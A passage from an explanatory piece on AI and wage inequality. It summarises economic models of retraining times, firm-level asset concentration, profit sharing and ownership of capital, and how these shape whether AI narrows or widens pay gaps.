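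In an extension, Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated how long it takes to retrain from each occupation to every other, and let AI shorten those times. The shorter retraining times alone lower inequality between occupations by about 9% in the long run, but only four-fifths of that reduction occurs within nine years. During that time, the reduction depends heavily on adult retraining, which first degrees don't provide.

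### Who owns the technology and who shares the profits

Wages also depend on which firm someone works for. In *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, Chen and Meng (2026) modelled AI as narrowing differences between workers while widening differences between firms. They assume that a novice and an expert who ask for the same thing get an equally good draft. If the expert's own work is worth 100 and the novice's 50, adding a draft worth 50 to each raises their outputs to 150 and 100, so the expert produces one and a half times as much as the novice instead of twice as much.

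Once workers differ less, profits depend more on what a firm owns, such as private data, computing power and a well-organised business. A few firms own most of these things. If they share part of their profits with staff, people at those firms will earn more than people doing the same work elsewhere.

Chen and Meng measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). With their preferred numbers, AI barely changes it, raising it by 0.005. The direction depends on how much of a rise in profits reaches pay. The Gini falls by 0.012 if 10% higher profits raise pay by 0.7%, but rises by 0.015 if they raise pay by 2.5%. Sharing more of the profits with workers increases inequality here because the measure is based on wages, and only workers at the most profitable firms get the larger share.

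Chen and Meng chose the 0.005 rise in inequality as one of six targets for the model to match, so it isn't evidence that AI raises inequality. Without that target, the model gives a fall of 0.009. They present the mechanism as their contribution, not whether inequality rises or falls. They conclude more firmly that AI increases inequality more where fewer firms control the assets that go with it. If open-source AI became a cheap commodity that any firm could use without large investments, AI would reduce inequality instead.

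The model's weakest assumption for judging channels is that training doesn't affect the quality of the AI's draft. In the Argentine experiment, more educated people gave AI more detailed instructions. Suppose training is unequal, and the expert gets a draft worth 60 while the novice gets one worth 40. Their outputs are then 160 and 90, and the expert's lead falls only from 2 times to about 1.8 times. Chen and Meng did test a version in which AI also multiplies people's own skill, and AI still narrowed the gap unless the multiplying effect was very strong.

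*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes a model in which skilled people check AI's output and pull ahead, while less skilled people rely on it too much and lose skills they had. Under some conditions, capable AI splits the workforce into separate groups. Teaching people to check AI's output would matter most in such an economy, and teaching it only to graduates would make the split worse.

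Levelling could also reverse as AI improves, as Cruces and colleagues warned. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), the workers weakest at a task are the first to hand it to a machine. This reduces inequality, but inequality may rise again as the machine gets better.

These models mostly leave out income from ownership. In the United States, the highest-earning fifth of households received 52% of all income in 2024, including income from investments, according to a document published by the BIS, an organisation of central banks. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that ownership of capital is already more concentrated than skills, and predicts that control of AI services will be even more concentrated because the most advanced AI models cost so much to train. No channel of training directly changes how concentrated ownership or control is.

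But ownership could change which channel works. The same paper suggests that AI companies are keeping prices low for now to grow. If prices rose sharply, large employers and university systems could still negotiate a discount, as Cal State did. People who teach themselves would pay full price or use a weaker tool, so self-teaching, the cheapest of the three channels, would become much less equal.
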